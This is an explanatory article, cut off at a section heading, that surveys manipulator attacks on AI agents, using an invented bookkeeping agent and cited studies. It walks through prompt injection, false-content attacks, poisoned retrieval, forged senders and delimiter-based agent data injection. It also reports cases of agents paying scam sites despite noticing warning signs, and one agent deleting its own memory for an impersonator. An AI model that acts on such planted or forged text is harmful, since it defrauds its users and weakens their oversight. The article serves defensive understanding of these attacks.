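# Manipulator-type attacks on AI agents: misleading inputs, edge cases and spoofed metadata

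## What an agent decides on, and who can falsify it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a mailbox, a web browser or a payment service. It reads, decides and acts in a loop until it finishes a user's task. Agents already handle email, browse the web and write software, all of which involve acting on text that other people wrote. An outsider who can get an agent to read their text can therefore change what it does without stealing a password or altering its code.

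A manipulator is an outside attacker who has no access to the agent's code or settings and influences its decisions only through what the agent reads or what the attacker tells it. The agent continues its user's task, often to the user's apparent satisfaction, but produces the result the manipulator wanted.

Most research on agent security concerns instruction injection, in which the attacker plants text that the agent mistakes for an order from its user or developer. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) sorted 98 papers, advisories and incident reports into classes of attack, and the class covering prompt injection and the hijacking of actions was the most common, appearing in 38 of them. A manipulator can also, without giving orders, state a falsehood that the agent believes (an attack by content), plant text that the model reads as a sender's name or the record of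 a tool call (agent data injection), or look for a case that the agent's rules fail to cover.

### A bookkeeping agent and its loop

Suppose a small firm uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent can read the accounts mailbox, look up suppliers in the firm's list, search its own notes from earlier weeks and make bank transfers. Its developer has told it to pay invoices of up to €5,000 from listed suppliers without asking, and to get the finance manager's approval for anything larger. Before the agent pays into a new bank account, a colleague must phone the supplier to confirm the change. On Friday the owner types a request to pay the week's invoices.

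The firm is invented, but the weak spot is known. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, lists values for sensitive financial parameters among the things outside attackers inject into agents.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, break the work of an agent into a cycle. For the Friday payments it runs like this:

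1. The agent context, meaning everything the model has in front of it when it decides, at first holds only the system prompt: the developer's rules and a description of each tool. The owner's request joins it.
2. The agent's software sends the whole context to the model, which returns a decision. Here it decides to call the mailbox tool.
3. The software runs the tool, and the tool fetches the week's emails from the mail server.
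4. The tool's result goes into the context, behind the rules and the request.
5. The software sends the longer context to the model, which decides again: look up this supplier, then transfer this amount to this account.
6. The cycle repeats until the model judges the task complete, and the agent reports back to the owner.

The model has only text about the supplier, the bank and the colleague who made the phone call. If that text is wrong, the model can send the money to the wrong place even if its reasoning is flawless.

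Text also stays in the context after it arrives, so a false statement in an email can still influence an agent several decisions later. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026) calls this session context contamination. Early in a session, an attacker introduces data that biases later steps without triggering a safety control at any of them. Microsoft's red team, which tests such systems by attacking them, found the technique highly effective and hard to detect, because no single step looks odd by itself.

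### Instructions, trusted data and untrusted data

Choi and colleagues divide the agent context into instructions and data. Instructions come from the developer and the user, and work roughly like code in ordinary software. Everything the agent retrieves or generates is data, which should inform the model's decisions but not direct them.

The data divide further into trusted and untrusted, and this division matters to a manipulator at least as much as the first. For an email in the accounts mailbox, the mail service generates the message's identifier and fills in the sender field, so Choi and colleagues count both as trusted. They also count the field names as trusted, since the email tool supplies them. The subject line and body are untrusted, because whoever wrote the email could put anything there. Much of the trusted part is metadata, or data about data, such as a sender's name, a page's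 address or the record of which tool ran. The model uses metadata to work out what the rest of the text is and how far to rely on it.

A conventional program keeps code and data strictly apart. An agent context runs instructions, trusted data and untrusted data together, and nothing enforces the boundaries between them. In slightly simplified notation, write I for the instructions, T for the trusted data, U for the untrusted data and A for the attacker's text. The attacker can add A only to U. Instruction injection succeeds when

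LLM(I, (T, U + A)) ≈ LLM(I + A, (T, U))

or in words, when the model produces almost the same output as if the attacker's text had stood among the instructions from the start. Agent data injection has the same form, except that the model treats A as part of T. An attack by content needs no such confusion. The model correctly takes A for something an outsider wrote, and believes it anyway.

Researchers disagree about how much of a tool's output to trust. In *SoK*, a systematization of earlier research, Dehghantanha (2026) places all tool outputs outside the trusted computing base (the components whose compromise would undermine the whole system) and wants developers to handle them defensively. Choi and colleagues instead label each field of an output as trusted or untrusted. The blanket rule is safer in principle, but it leaves the bookkeeping agent with little to check an invoice against,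 since the supplier list also reaches it through a tool. Labeling by field is more useful here, provided nobody mistakes "trusted" for "true", because the label only records which component produced a value. Choi and colleagues assume that tools and mail services are honest, but even then, a criminal who has taken over a real supplier's mailbox can send a fraudulent invoice with an accurate sender field.

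The Friday payment rests on four things, and a manipulator can get at each of them:

- **Who sent the invoice.** The agent relies on the sender field. The manipulator cannot write to that field, but can write a message body that the model misreads as containing one.
- **What the invoice says.** The amount, the due date and the account number are all untrusted data, and the manipulator can simply lie.
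- **Which payment rule applies.** The rule is an instruction and out of reach. The facts that bring an invoice under it are not, and somebody who knows about the €5,000 limit can split one large bill into two smaller ones.
- **Whether anyone made the check.** The agent did not hear the phone call. It finds a line of text recording that the call took place, and a manipulator may be able to supply such a line.

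### Access, aim and effort

"Manipulator" is a descriptive term, not a standard category. Published taxonomies use other names for much the same attacker and classify attackers mainly by what they can access.

Kim and colleagues distinguish three kinds of adversary. External adversaries can only alter resources that the agent may retrieve, user-level adversaries can give it input directly, and internal adversaries can access its components. They call the external case the most constrained but highly realistic. Dehghantanha lists five classes of attacker, and the manipulator fits two of them. The "malicious content provider" controls a web page, a document or other data that the agent might consume, and may never use the agent. The "external attacker (unprivileged)" also has no special access, but talks to the agent as any member of the public could. The other three classes are supply-chain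 attackers, insiders and compromised services. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) has a category of "adversarial content sources", whose owners control the content but not the agent.

The categories fit imperfectly for someone who publishes a tool with a misleading description. Kim and colleagues count that person as an external adversary, while Dehghantanha would probably place them under the supply chain. The person is a manipulator if the attack depends on the agent reading the description and treating it as true, whereas an attack that depends on malicious code inside the tool is ordinary software compromise. Truong-Le and colleagues make a similar distinction when they separately count two attacks through the same file, one relying on the model reading it and the other on code that runs.

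Dehghantanha lists seven aims for attackers, from stealing data to running up the victim's bills. Fraud is the one that concerns the bookkeeping agent. A manipulator who wants money has good reason to leave the user's task intact. The owner will notice if the agent abandons the invoices and does something bizarre, but a week's payments with one wrong account number looks normal.

An attack can take very little effort. *MATRA* (2026), a method for modelling threats to agents, applies threat categories from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to a deployment of the open-source agent OpenClaw. It rates the capability of a "malicious customer" who writes to the support address as low, but ranks this person as the most realistic adversary because the barrier is low, the access is direct and the motive is clear. It rates the capability of an "opportunistic outsider" who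 plants text on web pages as low to moderate, and that of a competitor seeking the customer database as moderate.

Some attacks require inside knowledge. Choi and colleagues, for example, assume that their attacker knows the format in which the agent stores its data. But such knowledge can be easy to get. In Microsoft's account of its red teaming, many of the most damaging attacks began with extracting details of the system's design, and often the testers only had to ask the agent for them.

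A manipulator acts from outside the agent, but the damage can spread inside it. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) does not classify threats as exclusively internal or external, because a malicious document may enter from the environment, distort the agent's reasoning, remain in its memory and later trigger an unauthorized action. Truong-Le and colleagues trace the same path in stages. An attacker inserts the content, the agent encounters and interprets it, an action follows, and the effect may persist or spread until somebody detects and contains it. When interpreting the content, they write, the agent may treat it as an instruction, as evidence or as authority, and any of these can serve the manipulator.

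Their figures give some idea of where attacks enter. Of 284 distinct attacks, 33 start in a tool's description and take effect when the agent selects or calls the tool, and 28 start in external content and take effect as soon as the agent processes it. The figures cover attacks that researchers have written about, which may differ a lot from what criminals do. They are also uncertain, because the two coders who first went through the sources identified 367 attacks between them and had only 164 in common.

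### Direct or indirect, instructions or data

*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) sorts attacks by whether the attacker addresses the agent directly or leaves something for it to find, and by whether the harmful material is an instruction or a piece of information. The names in the table are Schlichtkrull's, and the examples apply them to the bookkeeping agent.

| | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
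| **Malicious instructions** | Classic prompt injection: a supplier in a chat with the agent orders it to drop its payment rule | Indirect prompt injection: the small print of an invoice contains an order to pay a different account |
| **Malicious data** | Persuasive adversarial prompts: the supplier tells the agent a story that makes breaking the rule seem reasonable | Attacks by content: the invoice charges for goods that never arrived |

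Manipulators work mostly in the right-hand column, since few of them can chat with the agent. In 2025, Schlichtkrull described the attacks in the lower right cell as unstudied, though some research has appeared since. Forged metadata also belongs in that cell because it contains no instructions.

Papers define "indirect prompt injection" differently. Schlichtkrull uses it only for planted instructions, as do Kim and colleagues. Choi and colleagues use it for any planted text that the model mistakes for another part of its context, which includes both instruction injection and agent data injection. A claim that a product "stops indirect prompt injection" may therefore cover only planted instructions, or agent data injection as well. It is usually safer to assume the narrower meaning.

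Researchers at Google DeepMind have instead proposed a classification based on the agent. They use the term "AI agent traps" for content built to misdirect or exploit an agent that comes across it. SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind Researchers Map Web Attacks Against AI Agents* describes six classes, and The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* matches them to the parts of the agent's operation they attack. The right-hand column again uses the invented firm.

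| Trap | Target | What it could look like in the accounts mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | An invoice with text that the agent's software reads and a person cannot see |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | A payment reminder in such official language that the agent gives it too much weight |
| Cognitive state | Memory | A false account number that ends up in the agent's notes |
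| Behavioural control | Action | An explicit order to forward the supplier list |
| Systemic | Many agents at once | A false notice that sends the agents of many firms to the same bank on the same day |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human overseer | A misleading summary that leads the finance manager to approve the payment |

The classes overlap, and the evidence for them is uneven. The Decoder quotes co-author Matija Franklin as saying that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks, while another SecurityWeek article describes the systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as more theoretical. That description already seems to understate the risk to human oversight, since Microsoft's red team got past human approval more consistently than it exploited any other failure, partly by wearing reviewers down with requests. Getting past a reviewer is a lesser feat, though, than turning the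 agent against one.

### Two numbers for judging an agent

Researchers testing these attacks mostly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. If testers send the bookkeeping agent 200 fraudulent invoices and it pays six, the rate is 3%.

Even a low success rate is a risk because a manipulator can send another invoice at almost no cost. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of producing a payment, the probability of at least one payment in 50 attempts would be 1 − 0.97^50, or about 78%. Real attempts are not independent. A model that rejects a trick once will often reject it again, which lowers the probability, but an attacker who learns from each refusal raises it.

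The rate also depends on what the testers count as success. Schlichtkrull reports a "vulnerability rate", the share of attacks in which a model passes the planted information on to its user. The model does not transfer any money in that test, so the result is not directly comparable to one from a test in which the agent has to make a transfer.

An agent that refuses every invoice has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Evaluators therefore also measure benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks that an agent completes correctly when nobody attacks it. This measure includes mistakes that need no attacker. *MATRA* counts accidents among its threat sources because an agent that acts without human confirmation can corrupt a database through its own error. Benign utility also shows how much a defence interferes with ordinary work. If a defence cuts successful fraud from 3% to 1% but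 holds back one genuine invoice in ten, the owner has to decide whether upsetting suppliers costs more than the fraud prevented.

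## False content that misleads an agent without giving it orders

In an attack by content, the agent believes false, biased or incomplete information and acts in a way that would be sensible if the information were sound. Instruction injection instead relies on the agent obeying the attacker's instructions. Researchers have not settled on a name for attacks by content. Kim and colleagues list "malicious data injection" separately from indirect prompt injection, and researchers who study trading agents use the term "information injection".

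Schlichtkrull distinguishes orders from misleading claims using two messages that an agent might find while shopping for airline tickets. Both offer a ticket on the attacker's website for £100. One tells the agent to ignore competitors, even if they are cheaper. The other promises a refund of 90% of the price after three days. The order gives the agent no reason to buy, but the refund promise does. The agent should buy the ticket if the promise is true, because the ticket would then cost only £10. If the promise is false, the agent loses its user's money even though it reasoned as the user would want.

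This suggests a rough test for doubtful cases, based on whether the agent would have served its user well if everything in the text had been true. If so, the attack depends on a lie, and checking the facts could have stopped it. If not, the agent probably followed a stranger's order. The test sorts Schlichtkrull's pair correctly but works poorly on half-truths.

### Half-truths, jokes and pages with two readings

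An airline might truthfully advertise a £100 fare without mentioning a rival's £80 fare. Schlichtkrull counts biased viewpoints and omitted details among an attacker's means, so the advertisement could qualify as an attack. So could most marketing, and an agent that treated every advertisement as hostile could not shop. A more useful test is whether the agent ends up basing its decision on a false belief. The advertisement truthfully tells the agent that this airline charges £100. If the agent concludes that £100 is the lowest price available, it is wrong, but mainly because it did not look any further.

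An omission is harder to deal with when only the attacker knows the missing fact. An invoice might accurately list twenty chairs delivered in March but leave out the five that the firm sent back, and someone checking it line by line would find no errors. Full disclosure does not always help. In one case in *ScamWorld* (2026), a test of web agents on imitation scam sites, an agent made a payment even though the site stated that the deposit would not count toward the rental.

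Schlichtkrull places false content on a scale of intent that runs from honest rumours through satire and disinformation to "botbait", which people write specifically to fool AI agents. An agent that acts on satire may lose as much money as one that acts on a lie, but nobody has attacked it, because the satirist did not want to fool anybody. Intent matters when deciding whether to call something an attack, but it makes little difference to the defence, because the agent has to establish that the claim is false in either case.

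The example of botbait comes from eBay, where people posted fake listings when resale prices for the RTX 5090 graphics card reached $9,000. The listings warned human readers away and were meant to catch automated buyers. Because the warning is honest, the trick depends on a program reading the listing less carefully than a person would. Schlichtkrull expects more of this as agents spread, because people may have fewer qualms about cheating a machine. That is a guess about human behaviour, though the eBay listings are consistent with it.

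Websites can also show agents different content than they show people. A page's styling can hide text from visitors, a machine-readable field can contain a claim missing from the visible page, and a server can recognise an agent and send it a different page. The hidden text may be an order or a false claim. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, compared the two by putting each in the same hidden places on the same pages. With Gemini 3 Flash, hidden orders succeeded in one of 44 cases (2.3%) and hidden false claims in eight (18.2%). Averaged over all 13 models, the rates were 0.3% and 2.4%.

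Hiding text thus achieved little against most of these models, although the researchers did not test a server that sends agents a separate page. Defenders can also detect hidden text without judging whether it is true, because software can compare what a page displays with what the agent received. This comparison would not catch a false claim that the page displays openly.

### Why a filter on wording cannot be enough

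Suppose the bookkeeping agent receives an email notice that a supplier has moved to a new bank. Suppliers do change banks, and an honest notice can be identical to a fraudulent one except for the account number, which does not reveal who owns the account. A filter that examines only the wording therefore has to allow both or block both.

Schlichtkrull's general argument has two premises. The first is that an agent must let evidence change its decisions, since otherwise there would be no point in having it read anything. He calls this openness to persuasion "a feature, not a bug". The second is that the truth of a claim depends on the world outside the text, so a liar can use the same words as an honest person, and language models have made this easy. An agent therefore has to consider other evidence and who wrote the document. A filter trained to find stray commands will not help, because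 the document contains none.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, reach the same conclusion for agents that trade shares. An agent instructed to act on news should react to a report that a chief executive has been arrested. They argue that no defence based on content alone can detect whether such a report is fabricated. A defence would need to check the report's source or compare the report with the agent's own market data.

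The argument rules out only a perfect filter. A poor one might still be useful, and the best objection to the argument is that many scams are easy to recognize. Schlichtkrull's own sample attack advertises an investment returning 8–12% a month, or roughly 150–290% a year compounded, which a reader can reject without researching the company. Chen and colleagues also found signs of manipulation in agents' answers. They had a model rate each answer's credibility from 0 to 1 without telling it whether an attack had taken place. Answers averaged 0.39 after successful attacks and 0.79 after failed ones.

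The objection is right about careless scams, but a more careful attacker can promise 6% a year instead of 12% a month. Some of the cues an attacker does need also appear in honest writing. In Wang and Saxena's tests, two fake news items of about 30 words changed the agent's decision on all 15 stocks. When they removed the named source or the "BREAKING" tag but kept the claim, the success rate fell from 100% to zero. A filter that looked for named sources and urgent labels would also throw out real news.

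Models also fail to act on signs that content is false. In March 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed how an industry insider had invented a fitness tracker, the Apollo-9, and posted fake reviews of it across the web. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reported that the advertised features included "quantum-entanglement sensors", but a chatbot still recommended the device. According to China Media Project's *ai poisoning* (2026), the insider created the product and its reviews within hours, and several platforms were recommending it three days later.

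A fooled model is also a poor judge of its own answer. Chen and colleagues asked each model to rate its own answers to attacks involving consumer technology. Where the attack had succeeded, the models gave themselves an average of 0.61, while the outside judge gave 0.30. A separate model would probably be better at screening for surface signs, but it still couldn't find out who owns a bank account.

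### Nineteen models and sixty false documents

Schlichtkrull tested how readily models accept false content without help. He drafted 60 scenarios with Claude Opus 4 and edited them by hand, ten each for charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. In each scenario, a model working on a task for a user has found a document. The prompt asks whether the model should pass the information on, and the model answers yes or no with a brief explanation.

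The paper reports that the 19 models passed on 88.6% of the documents, but its individual results average 87.7%, so the overall figure is approximate. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, passing on the fewest documents (37 of 60, or 61.7%), while three models passed on 98.3%. Larger models did not reliably do better. For example, the smallest Llama model passed on 78.3% and the largest 95.0%.

The average varied widely by subject, from 99.5% for fake charities and 98.2% for useless products to 75.0% for healthcare and 71.4% for finance. Claude Sonnet 4 passed on all ten charity appeals but none of the ten healthcare documents. Schlichtkrull suggests that charity fraud is especially dangerous because donors want to act quickly after a disaster, before good evidence appears online. This may be true, but his test cannot show it, because none of the models could look anything up. Charity appeals may simply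 contain fewer claims that a model recognises as implausible.

A model's prompt also matters. Grok 3 passed on 91.7% of the documents with a plain assistant prompt and 65.0% with the official prompt used on X. When Schlichtkrull deleted the official prompt's warnings about trusting sources, the rate rose only to 70.0%, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the prompt. Fact-checks and warnings about the source lowered the rates much further.

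If the attacker's target is the user, passing the document on is most of the attack. For example, the user reads about a fraudulent investment in their own assistant's summary and sends the money themselves. Passing it on is only an early step in an attack on the agent's own actions. The models in this test saw a single document and could not search for other sources. They could also answer yes and mention their doubts in the explanation. Every document was false, so a model that always said yes would have scored 100% without evaluating any of them. The results show that these models rarely rejected a plausible falsehood when asked about it in isolation, but not how many of them would have sent money because of it.

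### Newer models, and agents that act

Those models came out in 2024 and 2025. Later experiments use newer models or measure something closer to an action, and they define success differently. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, for example, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shopping question and planted pages about an invented brand. The pages contained no instructions.

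| Experiment | Models | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlichtkrull | 19 | The model passes a false document on to its user | 62–98% |
| Chen and colleagues | 13 | The agent recommends what the attacker is promoting | 0–31% |
| Bi and colleagues | 10 | The agent recommends an invented brand after seeing it in its results | 27–69% |
| Wang and Saxena | GPT-4o mini in the main test | The agent changes its trading decision | 62% on average |
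| *ScamWorld* | 6 | The agent takes the harmful final step on a scam site | 11–35% |

Newer models seem harder to fool, but the problem isn't solved. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's product, though that doesn't show it is immune. Bi and colleagues tested another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, which endorsed the invented brand in 30% of cases when the pages merely asserted the claim and in 52% when they added ratings, certificates and reports. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 33% and 47%. The two studies' results differ partly because Chen and colleagues asked about health, finance, law and technology, while Bi and colleagues asked about consumer products and counted even a weak recommendation such as "worth considering".

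In both studies, agents gave a lot of weight to apparent agreement between sources. With Gemini 3 Flash, one planted page succeeded in 39% of cases, two different pages in 55% and three in 77%. Extra copies of the same page did not raise the success rate. The model evidently detected the repetition, but it did not detect that three different-looking sources came from one author. Bi and colleagues report that agents given ordinary instructions obtained independent evidence about the invented brand in only about 2% of cases.

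A real attacker will sometimes fail to get content to the agent, and these rates don't count those failures. Chen and colleagues assume that the planted pages reach the search results, and Bi and colleagues count only cases in which the agent saw the brand.

A recommendation can be one step away from an action. In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues invented "skills", add-ons that an agent can install, and planted three pages in support of each. GPT-5.4-mini accepted the invented skill in 17 of 18 cases and GPT-5.5 in 16, and in the OpenClaw cases GPT-5.4-mini also wrote out the exact command to install it. GPT-5.4-mini had been one of the safest models in the main test, with an attack success rate of 0.8%, so its resistance to fake product advice did not carry over to software. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none of the skills, but it also failed to give a useful answer in all ten cases when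 the researchers asked about OpenClaw without planting anything.

Wang and Saxena tested an agent that reads market data and news about a stock and returns an order to buy, sell or hold. Fabricated information changed the order in 62% of trials on average, compared with 14% for injected instructions. A strict trading policy gives the model a goal that injected instructions seldom override, but the model can act on false news while still pursuing that goal.

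Larger and newer models than GPT-4o mini were also misled. The larger GPT-4o resisted some kinds of attack completely but changed its order in 93% of the trials with plain false facts, and the newer GPT-5 did no better. Success also depended on what the agent was about to do. A fake panel of market indicators worked in 91% of trials when the agent was about to hold and in 12% when it was about to buy.

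The 62% should be read with care because the researchers counted any change in the action or the number of shares as a success, and a true headline ought to have changed the agent's order too. The agent also made each decision in a single call to the model, with no chance to look for confirmation. The figure shows how much a few sentences influence such an agent, but not how an agent with a search tool and a reason to use it would behave.

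*ScamWorld* is closest to the bookkeeping agent's situation because its agents could make payments. They completed nearly all their tasks on legitimate sites and usually stopped before the final step on scam sites. They were more likely to make a payment than to give away sensitive information, and they paid in 22% of episodes even when the site directed the money to a private individual. Some acknowledged that the conditions were suspicious and proceeded anyway. An agent may therefore repeat a false claim but refuse to make a payment based on it, or pay despite noticing that something is wrong.

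### Two campaigns on the open web

Criminals have begun to try this outside the laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in the summer of 2026, describes two campaigns in which attackers stuffed their pages with popular search terms so that agents would find them.

One site posed as documentation for a Python library, a package of ready-made code. It presented a $3 licence key as the solution to an error programmers might encounter. This claim appeared in the page's structured data, which describes the page to search engines, and in text hidden from human visitors that directed the agent to fix the error by buying the key. The site generated a fake key after a cryptocurrency payment. The page also openly offered human programmers the same payment options.

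Zscaler built an agent with a browser and a payment tool, set no spending limit, and tested it on the site with 26 models in a closed environment. Four of the models paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash was also the easiest model to mislead in the search experiments by Chen and colleagues.

The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, under a similar web address. Its structured data falsely listed the real DeBank domain as the publisher. Hidden text contained instructions for models to ignore their earlier directions and rank the site first, along with a claim that the site was DeBank's verified home. The test measured only whether a model would classify the site as trustworthy. GPT-5.4 did so when given the fake site and other web pages but not the official site. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when given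 only the fake site. None of the 26 models did so when the official site was available for comparison.

Both campaigns mixed false claims with orders, so the results do not show which caused the damage. The library scam seems to rely mainly on false claims, because a programmer's agent has a good reason to buy a licence that the software needs. The DeBank page relies much more on orders. To separate the effects, researchers would have to retest each page without its orders, as Chen and colleagues did with their hidden text.

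Zscaler, which sells protection against such sites, writes of "measurable real-world impact" but measured only its own test agent. It also found that the attacker's cryptocurrency address had received payments. These were larger than the sum the site asked for, and Zscaler thinks they may come from earlier attacks. The campaigns are real, but the report does not identify an agent that lost its user's money to them. SC Media adds that the same attacker's other sites asked for small payments to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses. Such payments would fall far below the bookkeeping firm's €5,000 limit, so the finance manager might never look at them.

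### Poisoned retrieval collections

Many agents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they search a stored collection of documents, such as a company's internal wiki, and answer from what they find. An attacker who can add false documents to the collection can mislead an agent whenever a later search finds them, much as a false note in an agent's memory can mislead it in later tasks. Wang and Saxena point out that this attack requires write access to the collection, whereas anybody can post fake news in public.

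The best-known demonstration is PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *When Information Becomes the Attack Surface*, adding five specially written texts for each target question to a collection of millions of legitimate texts produced the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, inserted forged documents into the search results of agents answering questions that require facts from several sources. Without the forgeries, the five models they tested answered 88–93% of one standard set of questions correctly. After an attacking program had improved its forgeries over three rounds, accuracy on that set ranged from 9% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 82% for GLM-5.1 across models and test conditions.

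Yet DeepSeek-V3.2, at its lowest point, adopted the forged claim in only 6% of cases. It got most of the other questions wrong without accepting the attacker's version. Wang and colleagues separately track what they call cognitive paralysis, in which conflicting evidence keeps the agent from reaching a conclusion. An attack success rate that counts only the cases where the agent adopts the false claim would miss this. At the bookkeeping firm, an agent that couldn't reach a conclusion would leave the suppliers unpaid, though the money would still be in the account.

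## Forged senders, identifiers and tool records

If an agent can't tell from an email's wording whether a claim is true, it can still consider who made the claim. For this it relies on metadata, such as the sender field, a supplier's entry in the firm's list, or the record of a search through its own notes. The system may hold a misleading value that the attacker chose, such as a display name or a web domain one letter away from a real supplier's, or it may hold the correct value and the model misreads it.

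The distinction affects who can spot the attack. A misleading value in the system looks the same to everyone, including the owner and any program that checks it. If the model misreads a correct value, the owner can open the mailbox and see the true sender, while the agent acts as if someone else wrote the email.

### Names that attackers choose for themselves

The chat service Discord lets users change their display names but gives each account a permanent ID. In an *Agents of Chaos* experiment, a researcher playing the attacker asked an agent for sensitive information about other users, and the agent told them to go through its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris". The agent refused again because the account's ID had not changed. But when the researcher opened a new private channel under that name, the agent could not see the earlier conversation and accepted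 them as its owner. It deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and the researcher was also able to change its name and reassign administrative access.

This single success came after several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner and failed. The paper suggests putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions so that the agent can check senders against it in every channel. That helps on Discord, but an agent that works across many services may not find a stable ID on all of them.

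Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code, records whatever author name and email address a contributor has entered in its settings. SC Media's *AI code reviewer fooled by spoofed developer identity* reports that the security company Manifold Security entered a trusted developer's details and got a reviewer built on Claude to accept malicious code. The reviewer read the author field correctly but wrongly treated it as proof of identity.

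A lookalike name is harder to call false, since the attacker does own the account or domain. Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026) describes a campaign on GitHub, a code-sharing site. One account copied a known developer's profile and used a name that differed from the developer's by one character. The attackers also relied on each project's README, the page where its owner describes it. In one test, Claude Code recommended a legitimate project but also passed on the installation steps from a malicious one. In other runs, it inspected the same malicious project more closely and refused to recommend it.

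Some of the metadata on these pages was harder for the attackers to control. One repository copied the name and layout of a project with more than 67,000 stars but had only 63 itself. Because GitHub counted the stars and the attacker supplied only the README, an agent that compared the two projects' star counts would have had a good clue that this one was an imitation.

Ordinary software can also accept forged metadata. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant ran certain built-in tasks whenever it registered a user's click, but it never checked that a person had clicked, so another browser extension could fake the click. The model did not misread anything, and programmers can fix the flaw by adding the missing check. The attacker also needs code running in the victim's browser, which a manipulator does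 not need.

### When the model misreads correct metadata

In agent data injection, planted text passes for a trusted tool's metadata. The attack exploits the way an agent's software packs data for the model. Choi and colleagues introduced the term in July 2026.

In the text that the model receives, punctuation and tags, called delimiters, mark where each piece ends and the next begins. They separate one tool call and its result from the next, records within a result (such as two emails), and fields within a record (such as the sender and the body). Only a few characters therefore separate the sender's address from the message body.

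An attacker can send an email whose body contains text formatted like the end of one email record and the start of another, with a trusted person's address in the second record's sender field. The mail tool correctly returns one email, with the attacker's real address as the sender and the imitation record in the body. However, the model may interpret the result as two emails and attribute the second to the trusted person.

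In the notation used earlier, where I stands for the instructions, T for the trusted data, U for the untrusted data and A for the attacker's text, the attack succeeds when

LLM(I, (T, U + A)) ≈ LLM(I, (T + A, U))

In words, the model behaves as if the attacker's text belonged to the trusted data.

The instructions are identical on both sides, so the agent keeps working on its user's task. Guardrails that check for a stray instruction or an action unrelated to the task will find neither, and those that Choi and colleagues tested barely reduced the attack's success rate.

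The formula also separates this attack from a plain lie. Choi and colleagues compare their work with a study of résumé screening, in which hidden text about invented work experience biased a model's judgement. The model correctly treated that text as part of the résumé, so nothing moved from U to T. An attacker will often combine forgery and lying, because a forged sender is of little use without a message. In a payment fraud, the message will usually contain a false account number, and the forged sender makes the agent more likely to act on it.

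### Why inexact punctuation works

Attackers have been inserting delimiters into data for decades. The best-known example is SQL injection, named after the language programs use to query databases. A vulnerable website builds its query by placing a visitor's text between two quotation marks. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by more SQL, that mark ends the text early, and the database runs the rest as a command.

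The database reads its input with a parser, a program that applies fixed rules of grammar. An attacker has to use exactly the right quotation mark, because the parser treats a curly one as just another character. The fixed rules also help the defender, because the website can "escape" each quotation mark by adding a character that makes the parser read it as ordinary text. A parameterised query is better still, because it keeps the command and the visitor's text apart, so the database cannot run the text as a command.

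A language model infers the structure of its input from how the text looks rather than by applying fixed rules. Even if a tool escapes every quotation mark correctly, the model may still read the escaped marks as boundaries between fields. Choi and colleagues call exploiting this "probabilistic delimiter injection" because it works some of the time, using marks that a parser would reject as delimiters.

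They tested several imitations on GPT-5.2, using JSON, a common data format that encloses records in braces and text in quotation marks. Attacks succeeded 41.8% of the time with escaped quotation marks, 43.3% with curly ones, and 38.8% with dollar signs in place of quotation marks. With parentheses in place of braces, attacks still succeeded 35.8% of the time.

The layout made more difference. Across all six models in the study, attacks that imitated a complete record succeeded in 31.3–43.3% of cases, compared with 11.8–20.0% for loose fields that did not form a valid record. Text with the overall layout of a record seems to mislead the models, whatever characters the attacker uses to format it.

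Results differed for web pages, where GPT-5.2 accepted every imitation of a page element that used the real delimiters but only 20.0–53.3% of those that used inexact ones. The lower rate offers little protection, because the web agents that the researchers examined do not escape these delimiters, so an attacker can use the real ones.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting a fix for planted instructions like the parameterised query, which prevents SQL injection. He explains that a database engine handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. He therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. The same argument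 applies to trusted and untrusted data, which also reach the model as one stream of text.

Models may still be able to learn to tell trusted data from untrusted data. In the agent test by Choi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 resisted almost all of the planted instructions. Nothing in the design of a language model separates instructions from data, so the model had apparently learned to do this in training. Choi and colleagues suggest training models to separate trusted from untrusted data in the same way, but they did not try it.

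In one case in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher sent an agent requests for restricted technical information, along with imitation administrator tags and false configuration settings. The agent refused more than 14 variations and described the tags as "words in angle brackets". The requests were openly improper, so the agent had reason to refuse them whatever their format, and its refusals do not show that agents can generally detect fake formatting. The forged records in agent data injection contain no improper requests. They resemble the emails, comments and buttons that the agent routinely handles, and only their position in the text shows that they are false.

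### A purchase, a command and a merge

Choi and colleagues built three working attacks on products already in use. In each, the user makes an ordinary request, and the attacker only posts text where anyone can post.

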